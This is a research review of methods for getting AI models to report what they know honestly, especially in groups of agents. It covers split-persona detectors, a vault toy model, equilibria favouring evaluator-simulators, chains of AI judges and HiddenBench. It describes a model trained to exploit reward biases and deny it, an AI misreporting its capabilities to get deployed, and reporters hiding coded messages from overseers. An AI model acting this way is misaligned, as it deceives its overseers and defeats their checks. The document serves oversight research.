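A report that contains something the text doesn't reveal is evidence of inside knowledge, as in the secret-word test of Activation Oracles. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession still has access to the activations behind its answer, but they had not yet tested whether it reports more accurately on its own answers than on another model's.

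In a similar comparison, Li and colleagues had their trained model answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. It was slightly worse at reporting that there was a hidden goal, and considerably worse at giving the details, than when the tasks were its own, but it still did far better than the original. Much of what it reported must have come from the transcript.

*Split Personality Training* (SPT) goes further in looking for inside knowledge by training a second "honest persona" in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off. The developers then switch it on and add a prompt that tells the persona what kind of fault to look for, and the persona writes a review ending in "pass" or "fail". They remove the review before the conversation continues, so the persona can't influence the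 main model's answers. Developers can make the persona as suspicious as they like without making the main model less useful.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, created the training examples. It wrote each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to bring out a fault. For an essay review, the second set might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The model under study then did the task under one of the two sets. Claude wrote the review that the persona should learn to give, with access to both sets and information about which one was used. A filter removed examples in which the fault was obvious from the text. This produced 28,321 examples from six models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, covering 11 topics such as sycophancy and goal misgeneralisation.

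The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit biases in its reward and to deny doing so. Researchers had invented the biases, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, so an outsider could not know about them. The persona correctly flagged 96.6 per cent of the replies that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3 per cent of those that did not, an average of 96.0 per cent. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B that read the same replies averaged 72.2 per cent. Before SPT, the biased model never admitted to exploiting a bias. A persona trained without examples related to reward exploitation also averaged 96.0 per cent.

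The comparison with the ordinary Llama is not quite fair, because that model was not trained to write reviews. Giving it the same adapter would show how much of the gap comes from practice. The persona's output is better evidence. It named the invented biases, and often an invented Oxford study connected with them, although none of its training examples contained the biases. When the researchers started it on an empty conversation, it listed habits such as asking German speakers for tips and paying Chinese speakers too many compliments. It had no reply to read, so this could only have come from the model's weights. Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to deny something often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be hiding, but this model evidently had the information.

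To estimate how much a model knows about why it gave a particular answer, rather than about its general habits, the researchers swapped the instructions shown with each response, so that a response written under biased instructions appeared with neutral ones and vice versa. The swap reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model trained and tested on its own responses, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on Qwen's. Gemma had no access to Qwen's reasoning, so the researchers attribute those 4.5 points to clues in the text and the remaining 4.7 to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call the estimate approximate. It assumes that the instructions reveal as much about Gemma's responses as about Qwen's, which may not be true.

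The most accurate version of SPT also doesn't read the exact activations that produced the answer, because its adapter is on while the model rereads the conversation, which changes the activations slightly. A version that kept the original activations averaged only 84.8 or 87.3 per cent, depending on its training data. This is surprising if the persona works mainly by inspecting the original computation. The adapter may do better when it is on from the beginning because it can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour, which makes them easier for the persona to find.

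The persona was poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included examples of them. The model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case an honest persona has nothing to report. The persona's accuracy, like an Activation Oracle's, is limited by the information it reads.

SPT doesn't rule out the evaluation simulator either. Claude wrote its reviews using information that a reader of the response wouldn't have, much as ARC imagined collecting labels from people who knew how the tampering worked. The persona could learn to predict what a reviewer with that information would write. The main test rules out a persona that simulates only an outside reader, because such a reader wouldn't know about the Oxford study. But the test can't distinguish an honest persona from one that says what an investigator who knew the biases would say, because the researchers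 had to know the biases to score the answers.

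## What does it mean for a group of agents to know something?

The methods described so far are meant to get one model to report what it knows. When an overseer questions several agents, it is less clear what there is to report, because a fact can follow from everything the agents have seen even though none of them knows it.

Computer scientists distinguished between states of group knowledge when studying networks of processors, each of which can act only on its own memory and the messages it receives. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) arranges these states in a hierarchy, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) is the standard textbook on the subject.

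### Levels of group knowledge

The hierarchy starts from a definition in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every world the agent considers possible, given its current information. A "world" here is a complete way things might be.

This definition is generous because Halpern and Moses credit a processor with everything that follows from its information, whether or not it has worked out the consequences. By contrast, ARC's informal signs that a model knows a fact include whether its computation uses the fact, although ARC doesn't treat any of these signs as necessary. Halpern and Moses don't think any single definition is correct, and they mention another under which a processor knows only what appears explicitly in its database.

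For a group, they distinguish several levels:

- **Distributed knowledge:** the fact is true in every world that the members' combined information leaves open.
- **Someone knows:** at least one member knows the fact.
- **Everyone knows:** each member knows it.
- **Common knowledge:** everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. These four levels are the same if the members share one memory and know only what is in it, but they can differ when each member has its own memory, as AI agents with separate conversations do.

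Everyone in a group can know something without it being common knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks her own forehead may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that he knows. Their father then announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, and Bob reasons the same way about himself, so both say yes the second time. Both already knew what their father announced, but they could not have reached the answer without the announcement. Telling each of them privately would not have helped.

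Agents need common knowledge to act together with a guarantee that nobody acts alone. In a well-known puzzle, two generals will win only if they attack at the same time, and their one messenger may be captured. However many messages get through, whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. If the sender would attack anyway, that message was unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so no messages would be needed at all. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication cannot create common knowledge if messages may fail to arrive. Agents can often attain weaker forms, such as agreement that everyone will act eventually. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) develops a notion of common knowledge for settings where the traditional kind does not arise.

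A group can also have common knowledge without sending messages. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and designers can give a group of processors the same information from the start. Copies of one AI model may be in a similar position, since they share everything they learned in training. An overseer who monitors only their messages would not see how they came to share this knowledge.

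To find out a fact, though, the overseer needs only one agent that knows it and answers honestly. A method that solved ELK for each agent separately would therefore reveal everything that at least one agent knows, but not facts that are only distributed across the group.

### The camera and the door

Suppose two AI agents watch a vault. The camera agent sees only a video feed that covers the door, and the door agent reads only a sensor on the door. On any night, the door opens with probability 0.01 and, independently, the feed is frozen with probability 0.01. A frozen feed keeps showing the same picture whatever happens.

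One night the picture doesn't change, and the door opens. There are four possible worlds to consider:

| Door | Feed | Probability | Fits the unchanged picture? | Fits the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | live | 0.9801 | yes | no |
| closed | frozen | 0.0099 | yes | no |
| opened | live | 0.0099 | no | yes |
| opened | frozen | 0.0001 | yes | yes |

The overseer asks both agents whether the feed is frozen. The camera agent can rule out only the world in which the door opens on a live feed, because it would have seen that happen. The three remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.9901, and the feed is frozen in 0.01 of this, so

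P(frozen | unchanged picture) = 0.01 / 0.9901 ≈ 1.01%.

The door agent can rule out both worlds in which the door stays closed. Its probability is

P(frozen | door opened) = 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1%.

Both agents honestly answer "no". But only one world fits both observations, and in that world the feed is frozen. The group has distributed knowledge of a fact that each member considers very unlikely. Even a perfect direct translator attached to each agent would not reveal this fact, because neither agent knows it. The impossibility theorem concerns a different failure, in which an agent knows the answer but gives another one.

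The overseer can't fix this by combining the answers in another way. A vote gives a unanimous "no", and averaging the two probabilities gives about 1 per cent. A Bayesian overseer who treated the two agents' evidence as independent would get 1.01 per cent, because the door's behaviour alone provides no evidence about the feed and an unchanged picture is only 1/0.99 times as likely with a frozen feed as with a live one. The agents' probabilities leave out the crucial fact that an open door and an unchanged picture cannot occur together on a live feed.

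Asking each agent what it observed works much better. The overseer gets the answers "the picture hasn't changed" and "the door opened", and can work out the rest. Halpern and Moses call this kind of step fact discovery, meaning that a fact goes from being distributed to being known by an agent. Their example is deadlock in a computer network. Program A might be waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. Each knows only which program it is waiting for, so until a detection procedure combines this information, none of them knows that all three will wait forever.

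Pooling information has limits even when all the agents cooperate. In 10,000 nights the feed freezes on about 100, and on 99 of those the door stays shut, so the two agents' combined information gives no sign of the freeze. Certainty also depends on the sensor never being wrong. If it falsely reported an opening on 1 in 1,000 nights when the door was shut, the combined evidence would put the chance of a frozen feed at only about 10 per cent. If it did so on 1 in 100,000 such nights, the chance would be about 91 per cent. Distributed knowledge in the strict sense is therefore rare outside idealised examples, although pooled evidence can still be useful without giving certainty.

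An overseer can easily ask two agents for their evidence and compare the answers. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported for CNN that Anthropic used about 950 agents to search DNA databases. The search covered 1.9 billion protein clusters, according to *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), which traces the main find to Claude reading the DNA directly and noticing unusual repeats. A single agent can do this if the repeats are all in front of it. A clue split between two of the 950 agents would be harder to find, because it could be in any of 450,775 pairs, and a clue split among three could be in any of about 142 million combinations. An overseer could not check them all by hand and would have to rely on the agents to share what is relevant, which experiments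 suggest they often fail to do.

### Voting on what happened

Combining the agents' information works only if that information is true. If one agent is certain that the door opened and another is certain that it didn't, no possible world fits both beliefs, and the overseer needs a way to settle the disagreement. The obvious choice is a majority vote.

Suppose three agents later examine damaged records from the night. They agree that the feed was frozen if the door opened and the picture stayed the same, and that otherwise they should assume it was working. They answer as follows:

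| Agent | Did the door open? | Did the picture stay the same? | Was the feed frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because the group accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that everyone agrees follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, also called the doctrinal paradox. An overseer who asks only the last question is told that the feed was working, while one who asks the first two questions and draws the conclusion decides that it was frozen, even though nobody has lied in either case. More premises can widen the gap between support for the premises and support for the conclusion. With five agents and three premises, if three of the agents each reject a different premise, every premise passes by four votes to one and the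 conclusion fails by three to two.

Neither procedure is always better. Suppose each of the three agents independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each premise. If both premises are true, voting on them separately gives the right conclusion about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for voting on the conclusion. If one premise is false, voting on the premises gives a false alarm about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for voting on the conclusion. An overseer worried about theft would probably accept the extra false alarms.

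The choice matters more when the agents are less reliable. An agent that is 70 per cent accurate on each premise gets both true premises right only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Adding more of these agents makes a majority vote on the conclusion less accurate, but makes majority votes on the premises more accurate. This calculation assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they are all copies of the same model.

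Voting on premises would still fail on the original night. The camera agent saw an unchanged picture, so it puts the chance that the door opened at about 1 in 10,000. The door agent saw the door open, so it puts the chance that the picture stayed the same at 1 in 100. They would split one to one on both premises, and two more camera agents would outvote the only agent that saw the door open. The overseer has to know what each agent could see and give its report more weight on that point.

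A group's "belief" depends partly on the rule for combining its members' reports. If an overseer asks what the group believes without specifying a rule, an honest reporter may have no single answer to give.

### When a group acts as one agent

Halpern and Moses show that a group's distributed knowledge is what a single agent would know if it had all the members' information. This is a problem for the definition of honesty that Friedl and colleagues use. The camera agent and the door agent are each honest when they answer "no", but if the pair counts as one agent, the same answer is dishonest, because that agent has seen both the picture and the door.

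Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group counts as one agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it does. They worry that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a larger agent with abilities and goals that none of them has on its own.

They make the test precise by comparing a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is one agent. The simpler model is a valid summary if

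P(τ(V) after change y) = P\*(V\* after change ω(y)).

Here V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V\* for those in the simpler one. τ translates values of V into values of V\*, and ω translates a change to the detailed system into a change to the simpler one. Changing the detailed system and then summarising the result with τ must give the same result as translating the change with ω and making it in the simpler model. A summary that fits only the group's past behaviour could fail this test once someone changed the group's circumstances.

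Their main example is a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward) called actor-critic. The actor picks the action with the highest reward according to the critic's predictions, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards received. Neither part aims at the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two can be validly summarized as a single agent that does. This explains why the combined system seems to have an incentive to manipulate whatever determines its reward, even though a standard analysis shows no such incentive in either part. An overseer could therefore get an honest answer from each part about its own goal and still not learn the goal of the combined system.

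A test like this could be too easy to pass, since anything "pursues" a goal under which every outcome is equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behaviour changes when their circumstances do. They prove that, under a technical condition, members that never adjust to anything cannot together form a non-trivial agent.

They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country could pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared these predictions with a forecast that pollution would not change. When each country adopted the median vote, the single-agent model's error was 88.6 per cent smaller than the forecast's. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which extends the Vickrey auction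 to group decisions, it was 95.0 per cent smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it was 9.3 per cent larger.

The same citizens can therefore look like one agent under one voting rule but not under another. The simulation is deliberately simple, and it may have failed with a random dictator because the countries did not behave like agents or because the neural network that had to learn ω did not find a good translation.

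The framework identifies a group's goals, but an overseer trying to elicit knowledge also needs to know what information the group acts on. Jørgensen and colleagues summarise an older account by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit that covers both goals and information. On this account, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process them, even if its members don't share beliefs or desires.

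The vault example illustrates how this might work for ELK. Suppose a third program receives signals from both agents and sends a guard whenever the door opens and the picture stays the same. The two agents still answer "no" when the overseer asks about the feed, but the guard goes to check the camera. The system as a whole now uses the fact that the feed is frozen, which ARC would take as a sign that it knows this, and the overseer has a latent knowledge problem much like the original one. Without the third program, no guard comes, and someone who treated the group as one well-informed agent would wrongly expect one. Each agent has part of the information but nothing uses the parts together, so the overseer's task is to combine the evidence. Nobody has yet tested this way of telling the two situations apart on real AI agents.

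### Several agents inside one model

Even a single model may contain something like a group. *Two challenges for ELK* describes a hypothetical AI whose opinions are spread over specialised sub-agents, so that what it thinks depends on all of them. If one sub-agent is nearly always right during training, a reporter could learn to repeat that sub-agent's opinion. The essay compares this to finding out what the US Senate believes by asking Joe Manchin, then a pivotal senator, which works only until the balance of votes changes. A reporter that tries to combine the opinions has the same problem as in the voting table, because several rules may fit the training data and only one may match how the AI makes decisions.

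The same essay points out that a model may also represent beliefs it doesn't hold. An AI guarding a diamond might keep track of what the thief thinks, what the guard thinks, and what another AI with the same sensors would conclude. The imagined AI would usually agree with the real one, so a reporter could read the wrong set of beliefs for a long time before anyone noticed.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues discuss a related possibility, in which the predictor does some learning of its own. A predictor that has worked out which objects are in a room might train a small model on the spot to simulate them faster. That inner model could have latent knowledge too, and a reporter built for the outer predictor could not translate it, because the inner model is different each time. The reporter would have to train an inner reporter. It might find an honest one, or one that answers as a human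 would, which ARC calls a "meta-human-simulator". One proposed remedy is for the outer system to identify the inner model and hand it to people, who could apply ELK to it directly.

ARC expects a realistic AI to contain many such inner models in a "complicated and fuzzy mess". It chose to solve the simpler case first, and did not know whether the inner models would then be easy to deal with or would be most of the difficulty.

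## Which theoretical difficulties carry over to groups?

Friedl and colleagues proved their impossibility theorem for one agent answering one evaluator. Extending it to groups requires reasoning from results about single agents and from older work on teams. How far it carries over depends largely on whether developers reward the agents together or separately, and on how much the agents can tell each other.

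### Teams that share everything

Suppose developers train the camera agent and the door agent from the vault example together, give them one shared reward, and let them exchange everything they observe without penalty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that planning for such a team reduces to planning for a single agent. The team loses nothing by sharing every observation, and its pooled record then matches the single agent's record.

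The reduction also shows that deciding whether the team can reach a given score is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Planning becomes harder if the agents keep separate information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem for two or more such agents is complete for NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

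The impossibility theorem should apply unchanged to a team that shares everything. Friedl and colleagues do not discuss teams, but the inference is short because such a team fits their definition of an agent, which depends only on the agent's policies. Together the two agents know that the feed is frozen. They can answer with what they know or with what a person watching the video would conclude, and if that person judged correctly throughout training, both ways of answering earned the same reward. The lemma behind the theorem covers any training, not just training to answer questions, in which two goals lead to the same best behaviour on the training data and very different behaviour elsewhere.

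ARC's counterexamples carry over to groups for the same reason, with the whole team in place of the predictor. A solution to ELK would also carry over if the reporter could read every agent's activations. But real teams seldom share everything, as Anthropic's test showed.

### Teams with separate information

Now suppose that each agent's observations stay private unless it sends a message, and that each message carries a penalty. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a standard model of this kind, in which each agent can accept the penalty and send a message to all the others after it acts. In practice, a limit on message length or a reward for finishing quickly would have a similar effect to an explicit penalty.

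The overseer sees only the video and asks the camera agent whether the feed is frozen. Some freezes are obvious, say because a clock in the picture has stopped, and others leave no trace. The team's reward for a night is

reward = a − c × m

where a is 1 if the answer matches the overseer's label and 0 if it doesn't, c is the cost of a message, and m is the number of messages.

The camera agent can predict the overseer's answer from the picture alone, without any messages. But the true answer may also depend on the door, so an honest team needs the door agent to send its reading. The team sends the fewest messages if the door agent reports only openings and silence means the door stayed shut. The door opens on 1 night in 100, so the average cost is 0.01c.

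If training includes only nights that the overseer judges correctly, both teams always match the label. The team that simulates the overseer averages a reward of 1, and the honest team averages 1 − 0.01c. Theorem 5.2 concerns strategies that are indifferent between two such outcomes, but this one favours the simulator at any cost above zero. That conclusion is also an inference, since the published work on costly messages is about planning, not honesty.

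Better labels help only up to a point. If the overseer inspects the camera every morning and learns of every freeze, the door agent's message corrects the team's answer on about 1 night in 10,000, when the door opens while the feed is frozen. But the door agent still has to send the message on 1 night in 100. Sending it adds 0.0001 to the expected nightly reward and subtracts 0.01c, so it increases the reward overall only if c is below 0.01, or 1 per cent of the reward for a correct answer. Developers could raise this limit by giving a larger reward for correct answers on the rare nights when the message changes the answer, as long as they can identify some of those nights during training.

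In this example, the camera agent gives its best guess and the door agent has learned that it gains nothing by sending messages, so neither agent lies. An overseer who hears "no" therefore can't tell whether the team is predicting the overseer's beliefs or has failed to combine its evidence.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a similar problem inside a single model. Several entrants for its prize wanted to penalise a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations. ARC replied that it sometimes takes fewer activations to work out what a person will believe than what is true. Another proposal was to train many reporters, each with access to a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets would allow honesty but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer activations, nearly every subset that allows honesty will also allow simulation. The vault has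 the same problem, because any group that includes both agents includes the camera agent.

Teams like this may also be less predictable than the theorems suggest. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that when sending messages reduces the team's reward, deciding when to send them is as hard as the general planning problem without communication. Training may therefore stop well short of the best policy, and Friedl and colleagues' results about agents that always choose optimally would not be enough to predict what the team does.

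### Agents with separate rewards

When each agent has its own reward, whether honesty pays depends on what the others do. The usual way to analyse this is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. For each agent i,

E[Uᵢ | πᵢ, π₋ᵢ] ≥ E[Uᵢ | π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ] for every alternative policy π′ᵢ

where Uᵢ is the agent's reward, πᵢ is its policy and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies.

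In an invented example, a worker AI guards the diamond and reports on it, and a judge AI accepts or rejects each report. The worker gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the one a human would give. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph over the lens, so a human would believe the diamond is safe. The table gives the worker's reward first and the judge's second.

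| | Judge goes by what the human would believe | Judge goes by the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Worker reports "safe" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Worker reports "stolen" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The judge earns 1 by following the human's beliefs, whatever the worker reports. The worker then does best by reporting "safe", and this is the only equilibrium. On a night when the human can see the theft, both kinds of judge accept "stolen", so the worker has no reason to report anything else. If training covers only such nights, an honest pair and a simulating pair are both in equilibrium and earn the same rewards. If training also includes hidden thefts, only the simulating pair remains in equilibrium. These two results resemble Theorems 5.2 and 5.1, but they are inferences from a toy game, not extensions of the proofs.

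The basic idea appears in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which points out that an overseer AI might do better by predicting what a human would expect to see another agent do than by reporting what the agent actually does. The paper makes this point in a single sentence that cites ARC, without a model or an experiment. It presents the behavior as an example of collusion in safety schemes that set AI systems against each other. Collusion may be the wrong word, because the worker and the judge in the table never communicate, and each would choose the same policy if it knew nothing about the other except how the rewards work.

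*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) offers a more general definition of equilibrium for agents that report information and then act on it. The designer sees all the reports and can make each agent's reward depend on them. The agents need not see each other's reports or start with the same beliefs as each other or the designer. With this definition, the designer can check whether honest reporting is an equilibrium under given rewards. It does not establish whether agents trained under those rewards would stay honest once the rewards stopped, which ELK requires.

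### Chains of AI evaluators

Developers who can't check everything themselves may have a second AI judge the first, and a third judge the second. There is little published work to draw on when analysing such chains. Friedl and colleagues allow the evaluator to be a machine, so their theorems can apply to each link separately, but they do not analyse a whole chain.

Suppose a person trains a judge on scenes that the person can check. The judge then grades a worker on many more scenes, including some in which a theft would fool the person. By Theorem 5.2, the judge may have learned to predict the person's verdicts. If it has, it marks the hidden thefts as "safe" every time. Theorem 5.1 covers learnable mistakes like these, so every worker capable enough to earn the full reward will also answer "safe" on those scenes.

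If the judge turns out to be honest, however, it can give the worker correct labels for scenes that no person could label. Even a worker that merely simulates this judge will answer correctly wherever the judge knows the answer. Much therefore depends on the link between the person and the first AI judge, and adding more judges further down does not secure that link.

The conditions of Theorem 5.1 also apply to this argument. It assumes that the worker can predict the judge's mistakes, which seems likely if both are copies of one model. Like the theorem, it does not cover the case where the worker can persuade the judge.

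### Different concepts and different beliefs

Ontology mismatch is already hard with one model and one human. If ten agents all use different concepts, an overseer needs ten translations into human terms. The agents also have to understand each other, and they form 45 pairs. ARC considers only translation from a model to a human, so what follows about translation between agents is inference.

Mistranslation between agents can produce a false answer even if every agent is honest. Suppose a third agent combines the reports from the vault. The camera agent reports that the picture is "unchanged", meaning that nothing large enough to affect its predictions has happened, but the third agent thinks this means that every pixel is the same. If the door opens slightly in the dark, the camera agent still reports "unchanged" and the door agent reports an opening, so the third agent wrongly concludes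 that the feed is frozen. A perfect direct translator attached to the camera agent would not reveal the error, because the error arose when the third agent interpreted the report.

If the agents were copies of one model, there would be only one mismatch to deal with, but the copies would probably share blind spots. If the agents wrote to each other in ordinary language, they would have a common vocabulary but could convey only what they can put into words. A conclusion that depends on a concept people lack might then never reach the agent that needs it.

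Even agents that share concepts can disagree about the situation they are in. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* models this disagreement with an extension of multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are causal influence diagrams for several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. In a standard MAID, all the agents know the true diagram. In the incomplete-information version, each agent has its own diagram of the situation, beliefs about which diagrams the others have, beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on.

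In the paper's running example, an AI under evaluation has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it can report them truthfully or not. It gains 1 if a human deploys it and loses 1 if the human doesn't. The human can see the AI's true capabilities and wants to deploy it only if it is honest. The AI mistakenly believes that the human can't see its capabilities and would refuse to deploy a highly capable system. It therefore always reports low capabilities and expects to be deployed every time. The human rejects it in the 10 per cent of cases where the report is false, so its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Honesty would have earned it 1, so someone who looked only at the real rewards would have predicted an honest AI.

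Standard game theory cannot easily represent this example, because it usually assumes that the players' beliefs all come from a common prior, a shared starting set of probabilities. The AI is certain that the true situation does not hold and the human is certain that it does, so no shared prior fits both of them. A Nash equilibrium still exists under mild conditions, but it may require the AI to expect random behaviour from a human it considers rational. The paper proposes a different solution for beliefs of limited depth. It first finds the best response at the deepest level, where an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, and then works upwards. With three levels, this gives the outcome just described.

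These diagrams could define the difference between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator quite precisely. The honest agent answers from its own diagram, while the simulator answers from the branch below, which holds its beliefs about what the evaluator believes. In a chain of evaluators, each link would add another branch. This use of the diagrams is an inference. They also supply only part of what ELK needs, because each diagram can have its own variables but the definition has no rule for translating one agent's variables into another's. A theory of ontology mismatch in groups would need something like the map τ that Jørgensen and colleagues use to translate a detailed model into a simpler one.

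### What a group makes easier

Overseers of a group also have some options that they lack with a single model, such as reading the messages between agents. In a single model, the step that reveals the frozen feed would be hidden in the activations. In a team, the door agent has to send its reading in a message, and an overseer who compares that message with the video can work out that the feed is frozen. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* gives a reason to expect useful messages. In the class of problems it considers, if every message costs the same, at least one optimal policy has agents send either their latest observation or nothing.

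Trained agents may settle on a different policy that works as well as the intended one. Entries for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize showed how this could happen in a small group, because some proposals rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI. ARC pointed out that the reporter could hide a coded message in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Ten yes/no questions of this sort are enough to distinguish 1,024 messages. Some entrants responded by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC then imagined a reporter that encodes its message in claims about things like the dark side of the moon, which no other answer constrains. ARC considered this a substantially more pessimistic assumption and gave prizes to proposals that failed only because of it.

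An overseer can also question the agents separately. The closest precedent is ARC's penalty on inconsistent answers, which applies to one reporter answering questions about many scenes. Separate questioning should catch agents that each make up their own story, but it works badly against simulators. They all predict the same human's answers, so they agree without conferring, and ten reports of "safe" provide no more evidence than one.

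Separate questioning is more useful when the agents can't see what the human sees. Suppose the overseer asks the door agent whether the door opened. Even if training has made the agent a human simulator, it doesn't have the video, so it must guess what the human saw. The feed works 99 per cent of the time, so after an opening it guesses that the human saw the door open and answers "yes". That answer is true even on a night when the feed is frozen and the human saw nothing. A penalty on messages helps the overseer here, because it discourages the door agent from finding out what the video showed. Developers can decide which agent sees which sensor far more easily than they can control where a fact ends up in one network's activations. The protection would fail if the door agent learned about the freeze another way, for example by helping to plan it.

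The third option is to restrict the agents' roles. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that designers can make collusion fragile by using many different systems with competing objectives, limiting which systems can communicate, and giving each one only the information its task requires. Some systems would propose plans and others would criticise them. Humans would choose between the plans, and other systems would carry them out or monitor the results. Any one critic could expose a deception. The essay adds that designers would want most of these features anyway because they improve the quality of the work.

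This argument is good against agents that need to coordinate to deceive, but weaker against evaluation simulators, which need no coordination. A critic that reports an undetectable theft gets no reward if the humans who reward it can't confirm the theft, and this holds for every critic, whatever its design. Restricting communication makes plotting harder, but it also turns more of what the system could know into distributed knowledge, which the overseer then has to collect from the separate agents.

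### How researchers and funders describe the gap

Hammond and colleagues write that the vast majority of AI safety research has considered a single AI system, often with a single human. Yet many of the more promising safety proposals involve several systems that check each other. Hammond and colleagues mention the argument that restricting communication, training data and objectives will easily prevent collusion, but they find very few investigations of whether these proposals would withstand collusion.

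The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* takes a similar view, as expected from the publisher of Hammond and colleagues' report. The foundation warns that oversight methods designed for individual agents "may not straightforwardly scale to large populations of interacting systems." It wants to fund ways of detecting hidden communication, tracing a failure to the agent or exchange that caused it, and testing whether groups of agents can subvert the controls on them. These methods have to work when the agents belong to different people and the overseer can see only part of what they do. The foundation also lists information design, which means deciding what to reveal to which agents. That choice mattered for the door agent, although the foundation's aim is to improve cooperation and it does not mention eliciting latent knowledge.

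## What happens to knowledge and honesty when models work in teams?

An overseer who questions a team of agents can miss a fact because the agent that knows it never passes it on, or because an agent reports something it doesn't believe. Researchers have measured the failure to share in some detail. They have studied misreporting mostly through its effects, such as an unsafe product. They have seldom asked the agents what they know and checked whether the answers are honest.

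### Clues that stay with one agent

Psychologists have studied unshared information in human groups since the 1980s. Anthropic's test with groups of four agents used a hidden-profile task, a design that *Consilience* (2026) traces to Stasser and Titus in 1985. In such a task, the facts that everyone has point to a wrong answer, and the right answer starts out as distributed knowledge, which members can reach only by combining what they know. A 2012 meta-analysis found that human groups talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones, and chose correctly less often than when everyone had all the information.

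*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* applies the idea to language models with HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents choose between three refuges. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels; that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers; and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has stopped the truck. Together, these clues rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

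The researchers wanted tasks that were easy to solve with all the facts. GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidates, and they kept the 57 that it solved at least 80 per cent of the time with full information and at most 20 per cent of the time with one agent's share. They wrote three more by hand and adapted five from studies of people. On the three handwritten tasks, they also tested human groups:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
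|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 agents used the facts better than people did but were worse at getting them from each other. Groups averaged 30.1 per cent over all 65 tasks and 15 models, but results varied widely between models. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 67.1 per cent, while discussion did not help groups of GPT-5-Nano. Models with better individual reasoning did not reliably make better groups. These models are older than Mythos 5, whose groups did far better in Anthropic's test, so the strongest current models may have much less of this problem.

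### Getting the clues out

To find out which step fails, the researchers changed how agents exchanged information on 18 of the tasks.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of structured exchange before deciding | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

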